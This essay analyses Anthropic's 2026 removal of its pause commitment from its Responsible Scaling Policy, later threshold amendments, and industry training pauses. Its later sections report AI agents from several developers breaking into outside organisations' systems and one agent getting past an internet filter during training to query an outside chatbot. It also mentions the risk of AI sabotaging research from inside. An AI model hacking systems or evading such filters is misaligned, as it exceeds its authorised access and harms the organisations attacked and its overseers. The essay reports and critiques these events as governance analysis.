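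This is one person's account, and it supports a change he wanted. But it is also awkward for his employer, and it fits what psychologists and economists would expect. He later explained that he meant the pressure people feel when they have to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives, so training staff to resist orders would not remove that pressure.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 future models will cross a dangerous threshold. If crossing it forces a pause, staff admit that 20 of the models crossed it and convince themselves that the other 30 did not. If crossing it doesn't force a pause, staff admit that 40 did. The public then learns about 40 dangerous models instead of 20. But the old rule would have stopped 20 models, while the new one stops none unless somebody chooses to act on the information. Honest reports are better than a flawed rule only if a company, a government or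 someone else is likely to respond to them.

Aysja drew the opposite conclusion from Karnofsky's account, arguing that a company may be unfit to govern itself if the prospect of a pause tempts it to misjudge its models, and that Anthropic had responded by committing to even less. Another option would be to let outsiders decide whether an AI model had crossed a threshold, much as headquarters in Halac and Yared's model audits a division's needs instead of asking its manager.

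Karnofsky gives practical reasons for not requiring outside review yet. A reviewer who judged Anthropic unfairly could do great damage, and the company could not easily defend itself without revealing confidential details. Many Anthropic employees also have friends at AI safety organisations and may donate to them, which makes independent reviewers hard to find. These difficulties explain why Anthropic moved cautiously, but they concern finding a good reviewer and don't show that capability thresholds can't work.

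Version 3.0 still gives staff some reason to understate a model's capabilities, because declaring a model highly capable can trigger outside review and, in some circumstances, a duty to delay. Anthropic also needs extra approvals when its argument relies heavily on the risks posed by competitors, which gives staff a reason to play down that part.

### When nobody can show that risk is high or low

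METR's original competitor clause assumed that a developer would know when its models had become dangerous and could then alert the world. Karnofsky now thinks this assumption was a mistake. More than nine months after turning on its stronger biological safeguards, and despite a large controlled trial, Anthropic still could not show whether the risk was low or high.

He expects this grey zone to last a long time. He thinks that if Anthropic paused during it, the company would look alarmist and its competitors could raise money and recruit staff more easily. He also argues that a company winning a race can propose a draw more credibly than one that has dropped out.

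Aysja replied that if nobody can measure the risk, no company knows which models are safe to build. Aysja saw the grey zone as a reason for more caution and argued that Anthropic had responded to the difficulty of drawing red lines by removing them.

Karnofsky and aysja are partly answering different questions. Karnofsky asks whether a pause would persuade anyone else, which depends on evidence that outsiders accept. Aysja asks whether it is safe to continue, and the answer depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the 2024 version of the framework, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so uncertainty counted in favour of stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the benefits of continuing justify the risks. The grey zone is a reason to doubt that a pause would work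 as a warning, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic's next model is safe.

### Revising early or escaping late

Anthropic could have kept its promise and used the existing escape clause later. Karnofsky thinks this would have sent a worse message than an open revision. Other developers would have learned that a company can drop its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient, without anyone reacting. In the meantime, Anthropic's staff would have been working toward two conflicting sets of goals, only one of which the company considered achievable.

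Williams and Freund compare three options that Anthropic had. It could keep the commitment and pause, which the company believed would make it lose its place in the industry and its ability to do safety research. It could keep the commitment and later invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to admit to constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow.

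Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also prefers an open revision to a quiet one just before a release. But he argues that the revision will make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He points out that the old escape clause applied only if another developer was reckless, whereas Anthropic can now be the first to cross a threshold.

An escape clause also has an advantage that Karnofsky's comparison omits, which is that the promise stays in force unless the developer needs the clause. A developer that revises early gives up the promise even if its competitors turn out to be careful. Version 3.0 keeps only part of this advantage, through its conditional promise to match careful competitors.

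### Was it the right change?

Williams and Freund viewed the revision rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it. They value the Risk Reports for explaining why Anthropic decided to proceed and for covering internal models, which can be dangerous even before release. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out of its public reports.

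They also worry that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted far more attention than publishing a report that admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead. This worries them less than it worries other critics, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Their final verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out its plans and on what its competitors do, since other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

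Much of the disagreement depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its original promise. If it would never have paused, dropping the promise mainly removed a threat that helped motivate staff, and it gave the company more freedom to report risks honestly. If there was a good chance that it would have paused, the public lost a safeguard that might have mattered when the danger was greatest. A lower chance of pausing makes it easier for Anthropic's defenders to justify dropping the promise but harder to justify having made it.

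The case for some revision seems strong. The old framework contained requirements that were hard to interpret and others that Anthropic probably could not meet in time. The case for removing the general promise to pause is weaker, because Anthropic could have replaced it with a narrower promise or let someone outside the company judge when it applied.

### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic did not break its promise in the narrow sense that it followed its own rules when it changed the framework. The framework had always allowed revisions, and the second version also contained the escape clause.

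Habryka objects to what the company led people to believe. He says Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the framework was binding and that he should hold the company to its thresholds. He accepts that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent. But he says the other employees never told him that the commitment depended on competitors adopting similar policies, and said at most that Anthropic would revise the details as it learned more.

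Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, helped draft the first version of Anthropic's policy and defended such frameworks in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right* ("RSP" stands for responsible scaling policy). When a critic said the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that it stated the conditions very clearly and accused the critic of not having read it. But in the same public exchange, he conceded that the security conditions were a fairly weak commitment to pause, since the company could always meet them with enough time and effort.

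After the 2026 revision, Hubinger said he had been describing what the framework required at the time, not predicting that it would stay the same. He also said he had always thought such frameworks would work mainly by leading to regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. In reply, Habryka compared the situation to a website that tells a worried user its privacy policy commits it never to share private messages, then amends the policy a week later and shares them. The website would have followed its policy, but the user would have good reason to feel deceived.

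Both can be right about the exchange. Hubinger described the text accurately, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would "actually" pause, which also depended on whether its leaders would change the text first. Habryka's account of the other conversations rests mainly on his memory. Karnofsky said he thought there was some truth to such claims, but he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who promised what and who relied on it.

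Anthropic's own announcements support Habryka. In 2024, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described the second version of the policy as more flexible while "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic might change its tests and safeguards but would keep that central promise. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

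Anthropic therefore followed the letter of its framework but broke the promise that many people reasonably thought it had made. It would have been fairer to say from the start, "We intend to pause under these conditions, but our board may change its mind." That statement would have earned less praise and perhaps motivated staff less.

### How much trust should remain

Some people had expected the reversal. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* wrote, apparently more than a year earlier, that Anthropic was unlikely to pause and wait for sufficient safeguards. The commenter also thought many employees had not considered this and were expecting the company to be more cautious than was plausible, or even wise. Habryka says he repeatedly warned people that Anthropic would loosen its security requirements before it had to meet them.

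How much anyone should revise their trust in Anthropic depends on what they expected. Someone who thought the company would almost certainly pause has learned a lot from the removal. Williams and Freund already doubted that it would, so they have learned less about what the company will do, though perhaps more about how to read its announcements.

Mowshowitz would treat Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent. He still expects it to behave better than its careless rivals, and he trusts a stand a company takes now more than a promise to take one later. He said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time and was significantly hurt by it. Anthropic's voluntary delay of a model in November 2026 is relevant, though a few weeks may not meet his standard.

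The revision should reduce trust most in promises that would require Anthropic to give up a large advantage later, such as its remaining promise to delay if it has a clear lead. It gives little reason to doubt promises that outsiders can soon check, such as publishing Risk Reports on time, or measures already in place, such as the company's biological safeguards.

### Would Anthropic's reasons satisfy Article 62?

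Article 62, the treaty-law rule on changed circumstances, has criteria of foresight and fault that are useful for testing Anthropic's reasons. The rule applies only to states, and neither Anthropic nor these critics argued in terms of treaty law. The company gave three main reasons: competitors might not adopt similar safeguards, regulation had not developed as it had hoped, and its tests had proved ambiguous.

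Competition is the weakest reason by this test. METR and Anthropic had both planned for reckless competitors in 2023, and Anthropic added a broader escape clause in 2024. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice counted similar foresight against Hungary because the treaty already gave Hungary a way to respond. The change also had not happened yet, since Version 3.0 says that the situation in which one developer pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen", though Anthropic considered it likely enough to prepare for.

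Anthropic also contributed to the competition by building some of the most capable models. Under Article 62, this would count against it only if it had broken an obligation by doing so. Habryka and Mowshowitz say many people understood the company to have promised not to advance the AI frontier, but employees have disputed that it made such a promise. A defender could also say that Anthropic had foreseen one reckless competitor, but not several close ones that would treat its pause as an opportunity.

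The failure of regulation comes closer to meeting the test. Karnofsky recalls that hopes for strict rules were near their peak when Anthropic adopted its framework in September 2023, shortly before Britain hosted a global summit on AI safety. Anthropic says it had hoped governments would help with safeguards that no company could achieve alone. If so, that hope could count as an essential basis of the promise. But the company did not make its promise conditional on regulation, and METR's September 2023 proposal discussed what to do if efforts to persuade governments failed.

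Anthropic also waited a long time to act on the poor prospects for regulation. Karnofsky says these were not a very recent discovery, and he was already pushing for the revision in February 2025. The company then issued two minor revisions, in March and May, that kept the old structure. A state that carried on like this could lose its right to invoke the change in circumstances. A defender could reply that a large company needs time to agree on a new framework, and that acting on the first bad political news would have been rash.

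People also disagree about whether Anthropic helped cause the political failure. Some commenters say its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a pause seem unrealistic by disparaging the idea in his essays. Williams and Freund think the company should do more to promote regulation if it believes its own argument. One defence in the discussion, of the kind an employee might make, was that publishing risk assessments and developing outside review help prepare for stricter laws. Another commenter questioned whether regulation had failed, because the European Union's Code of Practice already requires developers to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

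Of Anthropic's reasons for removing the commitment, the ambiguity of the tests is the one it can most plausibly call unforeseen. Anthropic acknowledged in its first framework that such tests were fundamentally difficult, but says it did not expect them to be this inconclusive. It also left its higher thresholds and safeguards vague, so its own drafting caused part of the problem. Under the treaty rule on separable clauses, even a genuine surprise would mainly have justified changing the tests and thresholds.

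None of the three reasons clearly satisfies every condition. Anthropic's strongest defence is that this matters little, because the company had a revision clause and so never needed an exceptional excuse. Hungary's case also suggests that failing the test doesn't show bad faith. The strongest criticism is that Anthropic foresaw the main difficulties, accepted praise for promising to act anyway, and then cited those difficulties when it withdrew the promise.

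### Did cost, publicity or delay separate the motives?

The revision took Anthropic about a year of work, drew hostile headlines and lost the company some supporters. Under the sorting condition, these drawbacks are evidence of honesty only if they would have deterred a company acting out of convenience.

Dropping a promise to pause brings the same commercial benefit whatever the motive. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $10 billion. A developer that drops the promise for convenience gains $10 billion. One that sincerely believes a pause would help reckless competitors gains the same amount, and might value avoiding that harm at another $2 billion. Only a penalty between $10 billion and $12 billion, enough to take away all the commercial benefit of going ahead, would deter the first developer but not the second.

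Anthropic's actual penalty was probably far too small to do this. The company's stock-market debut nine months later gave no sign that the revision had hurt it much, though nobody can know what the company would have been worth otherwise. Karnofsky says the long and difficult revision process shows that Anthropic can't change its framework whenever it likes. But internal meetings are about as burdensome for a company with a bad reason to revise as for one with a good reason, so the difficulty of the process isn't evidence that the revision was honest.

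Publicity did more to help outsiders judge Anthropic's reasons. They could check RAND's assessment of security and the state of American law, but not how much pressure Anthropic's staff had felt, how close its competitors were, or how hard it had tried to meet its security goals. Karnofsky had shown earlier drafts to some people and received many objections to how Anthropic would present the change. But the company published its explanation on the day the new version took effect, so the wider public had no chance to object before the decision.

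The year of internal delay was also too short to outlast the temptation to drop the commitment, because AI companies were still racing when it ended. The public had no warning either, because Anthropic did not announce a year earlier that it was reconsidering its promise.

The timing is nevertheless the best evidence in Anthropic's favour, because the company changed the framework before any model had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word. This resembles a researcher changing her analysis before seeing the results, although Anthropic had seen some of its results, since its models were improving quickly and its leaders expected to reach the more demanding thresholds soon. A company that wanted to avoid pausing would also want to drop the commitment before it applied.

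Anthropic's choice of what to keep is similarly ambiguous. It retained safeguards it had already built and dropped promises that would have become very difficult to keep. A company seeking convenience would do this, but so would one that had honestly concluded that the difficult promises were the harmful ones.

Replacement commitments could provide better evidence of whether Anthropic objected only to an automatic pause or wanted to keep all its options open. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, or required board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. A company that objected only to an automatic pause would have had less reason to avoid such measures. Anthropic accepted some new burdens, including reports on internal models and eventual outside review, but it set no minimum for spending or staff.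 Karnofsky's general reply is that any fixed commitment can misdirect resources as knowledge changes. A staffing requirement carries that risk too, but much less of it than a promise to stop development.

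## Other framework changes, and pauses no clause required, 2025–2026

Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment drew far more attention than any other framework change, but developers mostly revise their frameworks through small amendments that few outsiders read. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also stopped or postponed some work even though no clause clearly required it. The amendments are evidence about whether developers loosen rules as they come close to applying, and the pauses are evidence about whether a company needs a binding rule to hold back.

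Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, is the latest version in both its own changelog and METR's list. It was Anthropic's fourth amendment to the policy in the 134 days after version 3.0. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems unchanged since April 2025.

### Six amendments and their timing

| Date | Amendment | When the rule would have applied | Published reason |
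|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it develops models at the current one | Its models first needed the third level in May 2025 | Capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | No OpenAI model had reached the level that would block release | Other company policies can deal with it |
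| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider from its third-level security standard | Eight days later | Insiders add little to the risks the standard addresses |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic rewords its threshold for automated AI research | Perhaps early 2027 | Readers found the wording ambiguous |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its threshold for novel weapons | Perhaps within months | The new wording tracks the threat better |
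| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic rewords the automated research threshold again | Perhaps early 2027 | Discussion raised a case the wording didn't settle |

The expected dates for the 2026 thresholds come from the safety roadmap that Anthropic (2026) had in force on 5 May.

The first amendment was easy to miss. Anthropic announced a new promise on its web page of policy updates, to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but it mentioned dropping the older promise only in the changelog at the back of the policy.

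OpenAI didn't free any model for release by removing persuasion from its framework. It had rated several models "medium" for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked them. It now addresses persuasion through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning, and by investigating people who misuse its products. But the change did remove a limit that later models might have reached.

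OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any use of its competitor clause, and it seems never to have done so. This is fairly good evidence that it hasn't formally used the clause, but weaker evidence that rivals' conduct has never influenced its safeguards, because OpenAI can also consider rivals' models when it judges whether a risk is small enough.

### Eight days before the standard applied

Of the six amendments, the one in May 2025 came closest to the date a rule took effect. Anthropic's third-level security standard protects model weights against most thieves. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective on 14 May, widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated the standard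 eight days later, on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4.

In the changelog, Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a method anyone could use to bypass the filters was a more likely cause than theft of the weights, which few employees could carry out. For automated research, the company worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

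One could object that an insider who published the weights would also give everyone an unguarded model, and that fixing the filters later could not undo that. Whether the amendment was sound depends largely on how likely such a leak is, and Anthropic gave no estimate.

The explanation also doesn't account for the timing. Anthropic didn't cite anything it had learned that spring, and it could have made the same argument in October 2024 or in its March 2025 revision. By May it had to decide whether it met the standard. Karnofsky later recalled that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered a skilled colleague with authorised access, and the amendment settled this in the way that required less work.

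A defender could reply that people often discover an ambiguity only when they first apply a rule. That is believable, and it would also lead to an amendment in the final week. Anthropic could have offered better evidence by keeping the wider standard as a goal with a later date, or by asking someone outside the company to confirm that insiders mattered little.

### Moving the thresholds

Anthropic has had more trouble with its threshold for automated AI research than with any other. In February 2026 it still had a lower threshold, for models that could replace an entry-level researcher. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed that threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, which is close to what crossing the threshold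 would have required. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold.

One way to meet the remaining threshold is for AI progress to double in speed. In the July 2026 policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, two such years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

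The July amendment settled that the speed of progress is compared with its earlier pace, not with the pace it would have had without AI tools. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved this year's progress, but AI research tools bring it back to last year's pace. The tools have doubled the speed of progress, yet the threshold isn't met. Anthropic reasons that progress in such a case might continue steadily instead of accelerating. But if the shortage ended, progress could jump to twice the old pace, and the company would have had less time to prepare.

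The revised novel weapons threshold covers less destructive weapons but requires more help from the model. In its roadmap of 5 May, three weeks before the change, Anthropic was watching for models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new threshold includes weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, but the model must substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one. A model that greatly helps a team that still needs the specialist could have met the old threshold but wouldn't meet the new one.

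Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including those to both thresholds. Readers can learn from it that the company is applying new definitions, but not whether the change made any difference. Anthropic could show this by assessing each new model under both the old and new wording for one reporting period after it changes a threshold.

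Some of the later amendments tightened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in the public reports. But the same update narrowed guaranteed access to the fully unredacted reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees, because some details had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

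### One goal from start to finish

Anthropic keeps a better revision log for its safety roadmap than for the policy itself. The 19 October 2026 version of the roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) lists twelve dated entries. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026), an archive page, preserves the earlier wording of goals the company has completed, changed or retired.

One of Anthropic's first goals, set on 19 February, was for an internal method to find weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as its hundreds of paid outside testers combined. The company had "moderate confidence" of meeting the 1 January 2027 deadline, and planned to judge the result in a report comparing the two sets of findings.

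Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. The company had built an automated system and compared it with the outsiders on eight questions for each of three generations of its biological filters, making 24 comparisons in all. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied with it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks or months.

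The goal mentioned chemical weapons, but the comparison used only biological filters. The automated system also had to beat the best single human submission on each question, whereas the goal referred to the participants' collective ability. If one person finds the most serious flaw and forty others find different ones, beating the best submission doesn't show that the system would have found the rest. Anthropic judged the system's findings more substantial "in aggregate" and plans a longer post, which may answer this. The result still looks strong, but the company chose, ran and graded the test itself.

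### Goals that slipped or disappeared

Anthropic had less success with a second goal in the archive, its promise to make its training of Claude consistent with Claude's Constitution, the public document describing the character and principles it wants the model to have. The goal was due on 1 October 2026. Anthropic retired it on 19 October, admitting that it had tested its arguments about the model's alignment less extensively than it had intended.

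Anthropic had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution. The checks had found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a recent re-run found nothing either. That is a relevant reason to stop, but a check can find nothing because the data are clean or because the check misses problems. Anthropic could tell which by planting unsuitable examples in the data and seeing whether the check caught them.

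Alignment, one of the roadmap's four main areas, now has no goal with a target date. The company says it is considering which goals would be most effective. Further down the page, it still says it expects to have carried out the measures for upholding the Constitution by the time AI can automate research.

Anthropic had already changed part of this goal in July. It had first promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. It then said the 90 days would run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. If staff adopted a new version on 1 March and first deployed a model trained on it on 1 July, the deadline would move from 30 May to 29 September. Anthropic called this a clarification, but on a natural reading of the old wording, the change gave the company more time.

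Anthropic had planned to list by 15 May what it would need to work under extreme security measures, such as isolated computer networks, and to estimate the costs. Ten days before the deadline, it postponed this to 30 September, saying that it could reduce risk more by fixing ordinary weaknesses first. It also doubted that isolated networks would be practical within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes, listed the necessary controls and planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon, though it had put little effort into physical security. This work is stronger evidence for the stated reason than the May announcement, because a company that merely wanted to drop the project would probably have done less.

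Anthropic's promise to try not to lower goals just because it can't achieve them is easy to get around, since a team failing at one task can almost always find another that deserves priority. Some goals are also hard to fail. For example, by 15 January 2027 the company will either publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

The public log compares well with the preregistered studies in psychology, where researchers often failed to disclose deviations from their plans. The three goals that stayed in force kept their target dates between the roadmap's May and October versions. But the public version omits some sensitive details, and Williams and Freund point out that the system still depends largely on the company's own reporting.

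### Pauses after models broke into other systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's first training pause of the year followed. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. *Path to Astra* adds that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

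Anthropic disclosed a pause about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that a review of 141,000 test runs had shown that Claude had hacked three organisations.

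By 25 September OpenAI had announced a wider pause, covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the pause to an agent that got past an internet filter during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked it to incidents from the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU dates that decision to 28 September.

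| Restraint | Did a framework require it? | What could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Perhaps in part, if a suspected Critical model was enough to trigger the halt | The attack, which Hugging Face had detected itself |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Apparently not | The break-ins, if the three organisations came forward |
| OpenAI's September pause | No incident rule did, though the halt for Critical models may have overlapped with it | Little beyond traces that agents left on other systems |
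| The halted GPT-6.1 Astra release | Not clearly | That the model didn't come out |
| Anthropic's delay from November to January | Apparently not | When the model appears, but not when training would have begun |

The August case is the hardest to classify. When OpenAI announced the pause, it already suspected that Astra was a Critical model. Its framework requires a halt for such models until the company has specified safeguards. OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before confirming the rating. The framework's wording doesn't settle whether strong suspicion should have triggered the halt, or whether OpenAI had met the condition by deciding on new safeguards.

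The other pauses suggest that a developer cannot list all its reasons to stop in advance. Most framework triggers depend on what a model can do, but these companies stopped because of what their models had done. A fixed rule about biology tests would not have triggered these pauses. This supports leaving room for judgment, though drafters could also add incidents to the list of triggers. For example, a framework could require a pause whenever a model breaks into an outside system without permission, which outsiders might be able to verify more easily than a capability score.

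### The January delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026).

News reports differed on what Anthropic had paused. Scripps News carried a CNN report that Anthropic had paused the general release of advanced models, while Mathur and KTVU described a delay in training. The account from Mathur and KTVU is more specific. A company that delays only its next model's training can keep selling its existing models.

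Unlike the summer pauses, this one didn't follow a hack. Mathur reports that Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. The company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training. It had already moved dozens of employees to safety work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

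Anthropic's policy allows such a delay but doesn't require it. Since version 3.1, an appendix has said that the company remains free to pause in situations its rules about competitors don't cover. Amodei called the company's latest steps voluntary and said he hoped to "formalize" them over time.

The policy may still have contributed to the January delay. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The article's summary doesn't identify the part, but it mentions critics who accused the company of racing toward AI that can build itself, so the report may concern the automated research threshold. Crossing that threshold could lead to outside review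 or, depending on Anthropic's competitors, a duty to delay. Outsiders can't tell whether the policy contributed to the delay without knowing which part Anthropic activated.

Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security research can begin as soon as the company clears the model for internal use. He wants a law imposing a similar restriction for 60 to 90 days. A company that fears falling behind might reasonably accept a longer wait only if its rivals had to wait too. Amodei argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough, because a single company that ignores good practice could endanger the public.

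Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, may eventually be able to check such promises. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. If the company lets them publish what they find, they could report when a training run started and whether staff were using a new model too early.

### How much the pauses prove

These pauses count against the view that a company will never stop unless a rule forces it to. But most of those with a known length lasted only weeks, and Karnofsky thought that meeting Anthropic's old security goal might have required a pause of years. A company willing to pause for six weeks may still refuse to pause for six months.

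It is also unclear how much the January delay will cost Anthropic. Its shares rose 8% after the announcement, according to HuffPost Greece, although other news may have contributed. Investors may have thought the delay made an expensive accident or strict regulation less likely. If so, caution and self-interest favoured the same decision, and outsiders can't tell from it which mattered more. They also had no published training schedule to compare with the new one, so a developer running late for technical reasons could describe the same slip as a safety measure.

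A list of pauses also omits the occasions when a developer should have stopped and didn't. Suppose that ten incidents in a year justified a pause and companies paused after four. Outsiders who hear only about the four will think voluntary restraint works well. A binding rule might have stopped work after all ten, but also after twenty harmless incidents. To estimate how many justified and unnecessary pauses a rule would cause, outsiders would need reports of incidents that didn't lead to a pause.

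Those reports can arrive late. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a cybersecurity test, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to KTVU. A rule requiring developers to pause after such a break-in would have applied as soon as Google knew about it, but outsiders could not have checked whether Google complied unless the rule also required prompt reporting.
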